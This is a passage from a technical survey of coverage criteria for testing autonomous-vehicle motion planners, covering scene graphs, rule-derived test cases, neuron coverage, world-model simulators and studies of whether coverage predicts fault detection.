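Hildebrandt and colleagues tested the method on two vehicles in two simulators and checked whether it could tell real traffic scenes apart. According to the documentation released with *PhysCov*, the simulators were HighwayEnv and BeamNG, and the real data came from Waymo. Coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found, which supports the criterion. However, such a correlation is most informative between suites of equal size, because adding tests tends to raise both coverage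 and the number of crashes found.

The limit on distance can exclude the object on which a decision depends. Suppose the ego vehicle would return to its lane 40 metres ahead, and the planner passes only if the gap from there to the oncoming car is more than 50 metres. The planner waits at a gap of 45 metres and passes at 55, when the oncoming car is 85 and 95 metres from the ego vehicle. With a two-second horizon, both distances are out of reach, so the two scenes have the same signature. To include the car in both scenes, the tester would need a horizon of about six seconds, in which the ego vehicle could travel 10 × 6 + ½ × 2 × 6² = 96 metres. The problem arises because the ego vehicle's reach doesn't depend on the oncoming car's speed.

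Distances also leave out what the objects are. A traffic light returns the same reading whether it is red or green, and a solid line painted on the road doesn't shorten any reading. Toledo accepts that PhysCov is automatic and good at telling scenes apart, but criticises it for giving people little to interpret. A tester who learns that the signature (5, 15, 15, 5, 0) is missing from a suite still doesn't know what kind of traffic to add.

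### Who is where

Spatial semantic scene coverage, or S3C, addresses this by counting relations between objects. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *S3C*, turn each scene into a scene graph, which links vehicles, lanes, traffic lights and other objects by the relations between them. For the street with the parked car, the graph might contain these relations:

- the ego vehicle is in lane 1
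- the parked car is in lane 1
- the parked car is ahead of the ego vehicle
- the oncoming car is in lane 2
- lane 2 runs in the opposite direction to lane 1

A program simplifies each scene's graph to the level of detail the tester wants, and scenes with the same simplified graph form one class. The classes are easy to understand, so a tester can ask how much of a dataset shows a vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and a second vehicle in the opposite lane. Mode vectors and other topological classes describe how the ego vehicle moves around objects over time, but S3C needs only the scene at a single moment. Mühlenstädt and Bause also represent traffic as graphs, but they search for patterns drawn in advance, while S3C derives its classes from the data.

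The level of detail determines how many classes there are. RoadScene2Vec, an open-source tool that makes scene graphs from camera images, can sort distances into five bands, which Toledo lists:

| Relation | Distance |
|---|---|
| near collision | 0–4 m |
| super near | 4–7 m |
| very near | 7–10 m |
| near | 10–16 m |
| visible | 16–25 m |

Adding these bands for the parked car and the oncoming car would split the single graph above into 25 graphs (5 × 5). Leaving out the lanes would merge it with graphs of quite different streets.

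To find a useful level, the researchers trained camera-based driving systems and examined the images on which the systems failed. They calculated what percentage of the new failures in the test data belonged to a class absent from the training data. A high percentage means that gaps in coverage are a good warning of failure. But a tester could reach 100% by putting every image in its own class, so the researchers also counted the classes and preferred fewer. S3C did better than existing techniques at separating the kinds of scene that cause failures.

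They also tried sequences of two, five and ten images, treating each series of graphs as a class. A sequence can show that an oncoming car has moved from "near" to "very near". Sequences also make the list of classes much longer, since 100 graphs could form up to 10,000 pairs.

Every scene belongs to exactly one of these classes, as required, but a single class can still contain scenes that lead to different decisions. At gaps of 45 and 55 metres, the oncoming car is well beyond the last of the five distance bands, so both scenes have the same graph. A tester could add a boundary at 90 metres, but, as with scenario buckets, the planner would change its decision at a different point if the oncoming car drove at another speed.

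The quality of the graphs matters too. The experiments in CARLA used a generator that Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues describe in *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (2025). It reads the positions of all objects directly from the simulator, so the graphs are accurate but include objects the vehicle can't detect. Toledo gives the example of a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. Two scenes can therefore count as different even though the planner received the same information in both.

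Graphs made from camera images have the opposite problem. RoadScene2Vec assumes that every road has three lanes and assigns everything in the left part of the image to the left lane. On the two-lane street, it could put the oncoming car in a lane that doesn't exist. It also misses or misplaces objects. S3C applied the method to public datasets and found both promise and shortcomings. Junctions are difficult even with perfect data, because a detailed graph of one junction can contain dozens of overlapping lane segments, making it unclear which vehicles are in the ego vehicle's lane.

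### Splitting a traffic rule into cases

A complete scene graph may contain many relations that affect no decision. Traffic law offers a way to select the ones that matter, because a rule describes a situation and the behaviour it requires. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates tests from such rules, where the precondition is the description of the situation and the postcondition is the required behaviour.

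In their opening example, the ego vehicle overtakes a bicycle. The precondition is

the ego vehicle is behind the bicycle **and** at a safe distance from it, **and eventually** it is in front of the bicycle

The postcondition requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance until it is in front. "Eventually" and "until" are operators in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A program can check such a rule against a recorded drive by turning each moment into a scene graph. In one simulation, the ego vehicle met the precondition because it started at a safe distance and ended up in front of the bicycle, but it broke the rule by coming too close while passing.

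STADA splits a precondition into cases when there is more than one way to satisfy it. If the precondition contains "A or B", it creates three cases that don't overlap: only A is true, only B is true, or both are. With n alternatives, there are 2ⁿ − 1 cases. The bicycle rule has no "or", so it remains a single case.

A rule about following another vehicle shows the splitting more clearly. Its precondition describes the moment when the ego vehicle starts to follow too closely. In the next frame of the simulation, the ego vehicle must be too close to the other vehicle, in the same lane, and behind it. In the present frame, at least one of these conditions must be false. That gives 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, of which four are physically possible. In one, only the distance condition changes, as when the ego vehicle closes in from further back. In another, only the lane condition changes, as when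 the other vehicle cuts in. A planner may handle the first well and the second badly, so it makes sense to require a test of each.

For each case, the program creates starting positions that satisfy the first part of the precondition, then computes several routes for each vehicle and keeps those that differ most from one another. During the simulation, it slows the other vehicles when they are ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds them up when they are behind, which keeps them close enough for the rule to apply. It can set the ego vehicle's route, but the system under test controls how the vehicle drives along it.

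Saha and colleagues used eight rules based on Virginia traffic law, and a relaxed version of one of them. Together these have 15 feasible cases. They tested two learned driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser++, in CARLA, and compared STADA with three other methods. Two placed vehicles at random, one with as many vehicles as STADA and the other with ten times as many. The third, ScenicNL, used a language model to turn a written description into a scenario program.

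| Method | Cases covered with Transfuser++ | Cases covered with InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Random placement, ten times the vehicles | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| ScenicNL | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| STADA | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

STADA passed the best alternative's final score after 10 to 12 of 80 simulations. A coarser measure counts the rules whose preconditions were met at least once. STADA covered seven of the nine rules on this measure, and the best alternative covered four. A third measure counts the cases in which exactly one condition changes between two moments. Like MC/DC, it checks that each condition matters by itself. STADA covered 11 of the 13 cases, and the best alternative covered five.

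The result for ScenicNL is weak evidence of what language models can do now. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4, with one attempt per rule, and only three of the eight programs compiled. For a rule about junctions with stop signs, ScenicNL repeatedly produced arbitrary junctions, and most junctions in CARLA have traffic lights instead. The comparison with random traffic is more informative. Using ten times as many vehicles fell far short of compensating for the lack of directed behavior, and crowded roads sometimes left no room to change lanes.

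One rule that nobody covered required two vehicles to arrive at a junction in the same frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second. When the researchers relaxed "next" to "eventually" in the rule, STADA covered it, with the vehicles arriving within 0.15 seconds of each other for one system and 0.40 seconds for the other.

The second uncovered rule applies when the ego vehicle overtakes another vehicle by using the opposite lane, as in the street with the parked car. STADA produced suitable routes, but neither driving system would follow them, because neither had learned to overtake this way. The rule's precondition requires the ego vehicle to overtake, so a system that never does can't be tested against it. As with uncovered weights, a tester who sees this gap can't tell from the score whether the suite lacks a scenario or the system lacks an ability.

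Cases derived from a rule distinguish only the situations that the rule distinguishes. A single overtaking manoeuvre covers the bicycle rule, whether the nearest oncoming car is 55 metres away or 300. The planner that omits the safety margin could therefore cover the case and pass the test by overtaking when the gap is large. Saha and colleagues measured how many cases their simulations reached, but did not report whether those simulations exposed more violations.

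Someone also has to write the rules in a formal language. Toledo points out that Virginia forbids following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", which a program can't check until someone replaces the phrase with a distance, such as four metres. The language used for STADA can express 110 of the 114 sections of the Virginia code that apply to autonomous vehicles. An earlier version could fully express 87. It fell short on 15 of the others because it couldn't keep track of a particular vehicle. If the ego vehicle was close to one car, then changed lanes and was close to another, the program would report that it had been following too closely the whole time.

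### A map drawn from failures

Neelofar and Aleti use past test results to decide which features of a scenario matter. Their method, test suite instance space adequacy, plots each scenario as a point on a two-dimensional map, arranged so that failing tests lie towards one side and passing tests towards the other. The tester then measures how much of the map the suite occupies.

The first step is to choose the features. A program groups features that resemble each other, takes one from each group and tests how well the combination predicts whether a scenario will fail. It repeats this for all possible combinations and keeps the best. The chosen features still have too many dimensions to draw, so a second calculation reduces them to two. It looks for the positions Z that minimise

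‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², where Z = AF

Here F holds the scenarios' features and Y their outcomes. The matrix A turns the features into positions on the map. From those positions, B estimates the features and C estimates the outcomes. The first term is small if the map preserves the features, so similar scenarios stay close together. The second is small if a scenario's position indicates whether it failed.

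Neelofar and Aleti define three measures on this map:

- the **total area** that the scenarios occupy, ignoring isolated points
- the **failure area**, where failing scenarios outnumber passing ones
- the **coverage**, which is the total area divided by the area that possible scenarios could occupy

To estimate the possible area, the program takes every combination of the features' highest and lowest values, which gives 2ⁿ corners for n features. It discards corners that are unlikely to occur, such as those where one feature is high and another is low even though the two always rise together. The outline of the remaining corners on the map is the boundary. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022), an earlier study that used the same kind of map, one dataset occupied an area of 18.40 within a boundary enclosing 36.79, so its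 coverage was 50.01%. Another dataset's coverage was 32.69%.

The evaluation used two existing collections of tests. The first has 28,964 scenarios for Apollo 5.0, of which 12,932 ended in a collision or an unsafe distance. The second has 5,639 lane-keeping scenarios, and the car left its lane in 2,541 of them. Neelofar and Aleti drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios and varied the share of failing scenarios from 5% to 75%. They checked whether each measure rose with the number of failures. For comparison, they included four general measures of how varied a set of tests is.

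| Measure | Correlation with the number of failing scenarios |
|---|---|
| Failure area | Very high and significant in both collections |
| Coverage | Moderate, not significant |
| Total area | Very low |
| Average distance between scenarios | Moderate to high, not always significant |
| Shannon index (how evenly values are spread) | Strongly positive in one collection, negative in the other |
| Compression distance and standard deviation | None, or not significant |

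The strong result for the failure area is less impressive than it looks. A sample contained between 125 and 1,875 failing scenarios, and a region belongs to the failure area only if failures are in the majority there. Raising the share of failures will therefore tend to enlarge the area, whatever the quality of the tests. The measure also requires the test results, so it can't predict how many failures a new suite will find before the tester has run it. It does help to show whether the failures are spread out or concentrated in one place, which a simple count doesn't. (Many failing scenarios can share one fault, as the four distinct accidents among DoppelTest's 52 showed.)

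The weak results for coverage and total area are not conclusive either. All the samples were the same size and came from the same collection, so the area they occupied probably didn't vary much. A fairer experiment would compare suites that differ in variety and count the distinct faults they reveal.

The map is useful to testers mainly because it shows empty regions at a glance, and it takes less than 50 seconds to compute for 10,000 scenarios. Filling those regions is harder. The 2022 study describes constructing a scenario that lands on a chosen point as a challenge, and regards 100% coverage as impractical because simulations take so long. A region that looks full can also have gaps, because reducing many features to two puts different scenarios in the same place. For example, if the horizontal position were the sum of the two cars' speeds, a fast ego vehicle meeting a slow car would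 have the same horizontal position as a slow ego vehicle meeting a fast one.

The map also depends on the tests that produced it. Neelofar and Aleti take the highest and lowest values of each feature from the test suite, so if the fastest oncoming car in the suite drives at 15 metres per second, the boundary leaves out anything faster. They suggest using limits from the operational design domain instead, but researchers are still studying how to set them.

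Wider limits wouldn't help with a feature that is missing from the map. The planner without the safety margin behaved correctly at gaps of 30, 55, 70 and 90 metres. In a set of such tests, gap size doesn't distinguish failures from passes, so the program has no basis for selecting it as a feature. The map would then have no empty region to show that a gap of 45 metres is untested, and at that gap this planner pulls out in front of the oncoming car.

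## How can a planner learned from data be covered?

Criteria that ignore how a planner works internally, such as scenario classes or Neelofar and Aleti's map of failures, work for both neural networks and cost functions, but weight coverage does not work for neural networks. A network contains millions of numbers, also called weights, and training adjusts them all together. In one recent planner, the part that processes camera images has 21.8 million weights. Testing seven mutants of each weight in ten scenarios would take about 1.5 billion simulations.

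The results would also explain little. A tester who doubles a cost function's weight on lateral acceleration learns whether comfort mattered to a decision. No single parameter in a network represents comfort, so if doubling one changes the path, the tester still doesn't know why the planner preferred the original path.

### How a network produces a path

The most direct method is regression, where the network outputs the coordinates of a path. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes this as the traditional approach. The network can also output several paths and choose among them. *PlanWAM* (2026) produces 64 candidates, each with eight points. Each point has two coordinates and a heading, so a path is 24 numbers. Six small networks then rate every candidate for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress, direction of travel and comfort.

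Other networks choose from a fixed list of paths, called a vocabulary, which developers usually compile by clustering recorded drives. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles to make 262,144 paths. The network first scores shapes and speeds separately and keeps the best 128 shapes and 64 speeds, then the best 20 of each. It scores the remaining 400 combinations in detail and selects the one with the highest score. Longer lists lead to better driving. When Sun, Lin and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of an older planner from 1,024 to 16,384 paths, its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, rose from 85.0 to 87.4.

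A diffusion planner uses a network trained to predict the noise that a program has added to recorded paths. To plan a path, the network starts from random noise and, as *FeaXDrive* (2026) explains, removes noise in repeated steps. Different starting noise can lead to different paths in the same scene, so one run might overtake a parked car and the next might wait behind it. Fixing the random seed makes the test repeatable, but the tester then sees only one of the paths the planner could have produced.

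*An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers had evaluated several leading diffusion planners only on recorded data or in simple simulators, not within production driving software. The diffusion planner in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) has driven a real test vehicle, producing 10 to 11 paths a second on the vehicle's onboard computer.

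Some planners mix these methods. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), for example, combines a fixed vocabulary with paths from a diffusion model.

### A few readable weights

A learned planner may still contain a short formula at the end. SparseDriveV2's network estimates several qualities of each remaining path and combines them as the benchmark does. For the first version of NAVSIM, the formula is

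score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time margin + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A tester could apply weight coverage to the weights 5, 2 and 5, although Sun and colleagues don't discuss this. The next table uses invented estimates for the street with the parked car. All three paths are on the road and free of collisions, so the first two factors equal 1.

| Path | Time margin | Comfort | Progress | Score | Score without comfort |
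|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp swerve | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| B: gentle curve | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| C: wait | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The planner chooses path B, which has the highest score. Without the comfort term it would choose A, so this scenario covers the comfort weight.

Such coverage would be weak evidence of safety. The collision estimate multiplies everything else, so it has no weight to mutate. If the network wrongly estimates that a path is free of collisions, changing the three weights won't expose the error. The weights also don't affect which 400 paths survive the earlier rounds, so the formula never scores a good path that the network discards too soon.

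### Should tests make the planner choose every path once?

A fixed vocabulary seems to solve the problem of listing decisions. Unlike a numbered candidate in FRENETIX, whose end speed depends on the vehicle's current state, an entry in a vocabulary always has the same shape and speeds. A tester could therefore require at least one test in which the planner chooses each entry. (This is a thought experiment, not an established criterion.)

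The list has 262,144 entries. If a planner made ten decisions a second and chose all entries equally often, it would need about 3.4 million decisions, or 95 hours of driving, to choose each one at least once. Real driving is far less even. According to *FlowDrive* (2025), a million scenarios sampled from the nuPlan dataset might include 350,000 in which the vehicle is stationary and only one in which it changes lanes with another vehicle ahead. If a planner chooses some entry once in a million decisions, the tester would wait 28 hours on average for that entry alone.

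Some entries may never be a sensible choice, because combining every shape with every speed produces some sharp turns at high speed. Others are almost duplicates, but the criterion would still require a separate test for each. *CoSel* (2026) uses a planner of the same design, and in half of the training frames its vocabulary contains a path within 6 centimetres of the one the expert driver took, so neighbouring entries are probably only centimetres apart.

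Counting shapes and speed profiles separately would reduce SparseDriveV2's list to 1,024 + 256 = 1,280 items. *AnchorVLA* (2026) tries lists of only 50, 100 and 200 patterns, which a test suite might well cover. But the patterns in a short list fit real paths less closely, so the planner adjusts the pattern after choosing it. Two noticeably different paths can therefore come from the same entry.

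Full coverage would also miss the faults in the running example. Waiting because of an oncoming car and waiting because of a solid line could be the same entry, and so could overtaking at gaps of 45 and 55 metres. The criterion would be more useful for finding what a test suite omits. CoSel always keeps a speed profile for stopping among its candidates. If no test makes the planner choose that profile, the suite hasn't shown that the planner will stop when it should.

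Output impartiality, a measure from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), has a similar purpose. It is highest when a test suite produces all classes of output equally often. A tester would first have to group the planner's paths into classes to use it.

### Counting neurons and measuring surprise

Researchers have also tried to cover the network itself. Each neuron in a network combines numbers from earlier neurons into one output. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which is

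neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with six neurons, where the same outputs give 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. Later criteria divide each neuron's range into sections and count the sections reached, or measure groups of neurons. In a network that handles both perception and planning, a wet road could activate new neurons and raise the coverage without affecting the decision.

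Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that such counts reveal little about the value of an individual test. They proposed measuring how much the neurons' outputs in a test differ from those during training. In the version suited to driving,

surprise = −log(density)

where the density is high if many training examples produced similar outputs. A second version uses the distance to other classes, which doesn't suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

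The tester turns surprise into coverage by dividing the range from zero to a chosen maximum into buckets and counting the share that contain a test. The range needs a maximum because surprise has no upper limit, and a very surprising input, such as a photograph of a kitchen, may be irrelevant. With ten buckets, ten tests can achieve 100% coverage. Gaps of 45 and 55 metres may have the same surprise value, in which case testing one makes testing the other look redundant.

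### Weak links with faults

Doubts about neuron coverage appeared early. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage testing had probably found faults because its search was designed to fool the network, not because of the coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with one of two robustness measures and no significant correlation with the other.

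Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which steer a car from camera images. They altered images slightly to make the networks fail and, in some suites, also to make them activate more neurons. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of failures, and 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. The failures all came from altered images, so the study doesn't settle whether neuron coverage helps to find scenes where a planner misjudges a gap.

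*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) found that ranking individual tests by their raw surprise values often worked better than using surprise coverage.

Newer criteria have also drawn objections. NeuraL Coverage (NLC, 2023) avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite finds at least as many faults.

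The NLC paper suggests counting a test only if it raises the NLC value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the tests changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it can't be expressed as a percentage or show when to stop testing.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined seven coverage criteria on language models built from transformers, a type of network that PlanWAM also uses. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The criteria were better at recognising varied test suites, doing so in 26 of 33 set-ups.

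Researchers now often use coverage as a baseline for other methods. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) includes two neuron criteria among 23 techniques for deciding which tests to run first, and describes such criteria as less effective. *ADEPT* (2026) offers neuron coverage, surprise, mutation scores and coverage of decision boundaries in one tool. Of these, boundary coverage best fits a planner tester's needs because it concerns the points where the output changes from one class to another. A planner that picks from a vocabulary of paths has such boundaries between its entries, but a planner that outputs coordinates directly has none until someone sorts its paths into classes.

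### Tests from simulators that generate traffic

Learned models can also produce the tests. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses the same diffusion model to plan the ego vehicle's path and to generate dangerous traffic, such as aggressive cut-ins. The generated traffic exposed failures in other planners that standard benchmarks had missed. Some simulators use a world model, a network that generates what the vehicle's cameras would see as it drives.

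In a simulator that reacts to the planner, the same starting point can lead to different traffic for each planner. If the ego vehicle pulls out too early, the oncoming driver may brake and hide the mistake. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu et al., 2026) therefore treats a test as a scenario family, defined by a map, a route, a starting state, the weather, the behaviour of other road users, a written prompt and a set of random seeds. Each run is one member of the family.

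The simulator may not deliver what the tester requested. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only cars. WM-Cov therefore distinguishes three sets of bins, or categories of conditions and behaviour. Let Q be the requested bins, R the realized bins (those that actually occurred) and V the realized bins backed by valid evidence. The three coverage measures are

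- requested-to-realized coverage = |R ∩ Q| / |Q|
- realized-to-valid coverage = |V| / |R|
- valid coverage = |V ∩ Q| / |Q|

Suppose a tester requests 20 bins. The simulator produces 16 of them and 4 others, and valid runs support 10 of the requested bins and 2 of the others. The three values are 16/20 = 80%, 12/20 = 60% and 10/20 = 50%.

### Why a generated crash may not count

A crash is valid evidence only if it could plausibly have happened. If a simulator error makes an oncoming car jump ten metres forward between two frames, the ego vehicle may hit it however good the planner is. Cui and colleagues also give the example of an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulator's map.

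Researchers examined 1,219 events from TeraSim, a generative traffic simulator, and classified 690 (57%) as artefacts, 299 as valid dangerous situations and 230 as valid failures. Of these events, 230 were collisions and 989 were hard braking, so the artefacts were apparently all hard braking. The results show that alarming events can be artefacts, but they don't measure how often a world model generates a false crash.

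Cui and colleagues then compared ways of selecting 100 of these events as evidence.

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Highest coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov combined broad coverage with valid failures. Its failures included no artefacts, partly because its selection score penalises events already labelled as artefacts, so this result depends on the labels. Cui and colleagues checked 141 events themselves and found that the labels agreed perfectly on artefacts, but exact agreement across all categories was only 41%. Most disagreements were about whether a failure was new or a duplicate, which affects the number of failure types a tester reports.

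### 360 requests, 304 complete runs

The main experiment used DriveArena, a simulator in which one component moves the traffic and a world model generates the camera images. Cui and colleagues tested two learned planners, UniAD and VAD, with six prompts, including fog with cyclists and a lane closed for construction. They requested 15 runs for each combination of planner, prompt and duration.

| Planner | Duration | Requested | Fully realized |
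|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5.0 s | 90 | 84 |
| UniAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 58 |
| VAD | 5.0 s | 90 | 90 |
| VAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 72 |
| **Total** | | **360** | **304** |

The other 56 runs were only partly realized. In all 15 longer runs with UniAD and the default cloudy weather, the simulator produced some data but the planner never responded. A tester who counted requests would include these 15 as tests of UniAD, even though it did not drive in any of them. In a second set of 80 runs, on different routes and with two of the prompts, 74 were fully realized.

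These numbers measure how reliably the simulator and planner worked together. Cui and colleagues don't present them as evidence that either planner is safe, that the images were realistic or that the testing was sufficient.

### When does WM-Cov allow testing to stop?

WM-Cov's stopping rule looks at the most recent runs, in a window whose length the tester chooses. Testing may stop when three quantities fall below tolerances that the tester also sets:

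- the growth in valid coverage within the window
- the number of new types of valid failure within the window
- the width of the uncertainty interval around the estimated rate of failures or dangerous situations

The share of artefacts must also stay below a limit, and no required bin may remain empty.

Cui and colleagues demonstrated a version of the rule on a pool of runs they had built to resemble a world model's output. WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs. Selecting for coverage alone took 109 runs and reached higher coverage, but it included invalid evidence. As they describe it, this version of the rule checked coverage growth, new failure types and artefacts, but not the uncertainty of the failure rate.

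That omission matters with so few runs. If 10% of 66 randomly chosen runs failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 14 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 140 runs, and to 1 point about 14,000. WM-Cov is also more likely to select risky runs, so their failure rate would probably be higher than the true rate. A tester would need a separate random sample to estimate the true rate.

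The window can also mislead, because a type of failure that occurs in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in a window of 20. Cui and colleagues let the tester choose the window and tolerances, and state that their evidence does not establish a universal number of runs.

Even with strict tolerances, coverage may stop growing because the simulator can't produce new kinds of situations. If its oncoming drivers always brake for the ego vehicle, the planner without the safety margin could pull out at a gap of 45 metres in every run and never collide. More runs would not reveal the fault unless the tester thought to include drivers who don't brake.

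## Do suites that score well find more faults, and do the scores say when to stop?

A coverage score can help a tester decide when to stop only if test suites with higher scores find more faults. This is hard to check. Under most criteria, adding tests to a suite can raise its coverage and the number of faults it finds, but can't lower either. Larger suites therefore tend to score higher and find more faults, even if the criterion is worthless.

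### Coverage, faults and the size of the suite

Suppose a tester sorts traffic into 50 classes, and a random generator produces each class equally often. The planner has one fault, and every scenario has a 2% chance of exposing it, whatever its class.

| Scenarios in the suite | Expected coverage of the classes | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 87% | 87% |

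The columns agree because both equal 1 − 0.98ⁿ for a suite of n scenarios. Across suites of different sizes, coverage would predict fault detection very well, even though the classes have nothing to do with the fault. Among suites of 100 scenarios, those that covered more classes would be no more likely to expose it. Suite size could also explain the high correlation between PhysCov's coverage and crashes, if the suites differed in size.

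One remedy is to compare only suites of equal size. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five Java projects and counted the mutants each suite killed. The correlation between coverage and killed mutants was moderate to strong when they ignored size, but negligible to moderate among suites of the same size. In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues compared the complete suites of 250 Java projects. They found a strong correlation, and adding suite size to their model did not improve its predictions.

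Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that holding size fixed is a mistake. Developers write tests to exercise new features or reach uncovered code, rather than drawing them at random until they have a certain number. Larger test sets may also find more faults partly because they cover more code, in which case holding size fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

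They also object that a suite either detects a given fault or doesn't, while coverage varies continuously, and the correlation between two such quantities can't reach 1. If coverage follows a normal distribution and half of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is about 0.8. If 90% detect it, the maximum is 0.58. For one real fault in their data, 23 of the 6,068 tests expose it. A random suite containing a tenth of these tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so about 91% of such suites detect the fault. Even if coverage predicted detection as well as it could, the correlation would be only moderate.

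In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for Java methods with known bugs. The number of tests in a suite was only weakly related to how many mutants it killed or how many real bugs it found. Models that wrote suites with higher average coverage also tended to write suites that killed more mutants, but among suites from the same model, coverage predicted very little.

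Coverage helped show which models' tests would catch bugs introduced later when the tests were written from correct code, but it was unreliable when the code already contained the bug. A test generated from faulty code can record the faulty output as the expected one, so it covers the faulty line and still passes. Code coverage doesn't take the oracle into account, and a suite with no oracle can reach 100%, as *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out.

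Testers of planners can avoid part of the dispute over suite size by giving two methods the same computing time and counting the distinct faults each finds. The comparison is fair even if one method runs many short scenarios and the other runs a few long ones.

### Situation coverage

Rob Alexander of the University of York and several co-authors have used this kind of comparison to test a criterion called situation coverage. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) introduced it in *Situation coverage* as a measure of whether tests include an adequate range of the situations an autonomous robot can get into. A situation consists of a starting state and rules for how it develops, so other road users may react to the vehicle.

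Their main example combines junctions with road users. A junction either has or lacks a road in each of four directions, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes after excluding the one with no roads. The other road user can be a car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian, so there are 15 × 4 = 60 cases to cover. Covering shapes and road users separately would leave only 15 + 4 = 19 cases, but the vehicle might then never meet a bicycle at a crossroads.

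Alexander and colleagues prefer to count a situation as covered only after the run, when the tester can check that the encounter took place, because placing a lorry and a T-junction on the same map doesn't guarantee that the vehicle meets the lorry at the junction. An encounter counts only if the vehicle has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule, for example by changing course to avoid a collision.

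Alexander and colleagues admit that a suite could cover all 60 boxes and still miss a fault. For example, a vehicle might assume that bicycles accelerate like cars, and so turn across a junction before a bicycle has cleared it. A test exposes this fault only if both arrive from suitable directions at suitable times, and the boxes specify neither. As with equivalence partitioning, the criterion assumes that the vehicle fails in the same way throughout a box. They call this the uniformity hypothesis and say that a convincing criterion needs a theory to justify it. They also expected experiments to show that the method finds faults cost-effectively.

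### 216 cells and seven faults

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tried the method on a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a network of straight roads, junctions and dead ends, with parked and moving cars in the way. The simulation recorded an accident if the car hit something, left the road or crossed the centre line without justification.

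They described each map by three distances:

- from the target to the previous junction
- from the target to the nearest obstacle
- from the car's starting point to the target

Dividing each distance into six levels gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and simulated a map only if its cell was still empty. The random method had the same computing time and simulated every map it generated. Both methods ran each simulated map seven times, each time with a different fault planted in the car's software. For example, one fault shifted the points the car steers towards slightly north-east, and another halved its detection range for road markings. The researchers repeated the experiment five times.

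| Average result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Coverage more than doubled, but both methods found every fault. In a further experiment, Hawkins and Alexander produced sets of maps with coverage from about 38% to 68% and counted how many runs revealed a fault. Coverage explained only 17% of the variation in that number (r² = 0.17).

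This is weaker evidence against situation coverage than it may seem. Once random testing has found all seven faults, no other method can find more. Hawkins and Alexander had planted 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger, because the car had an accident in about a third of its runs even when no fault was active. If a planted fault ran without doing harm and the car had one of these accidents anyway, the program counted the fault as found on that map. At that rate, seven harmless faults would produce about 2.3 apparent discoveries per map (7 × 1/3).

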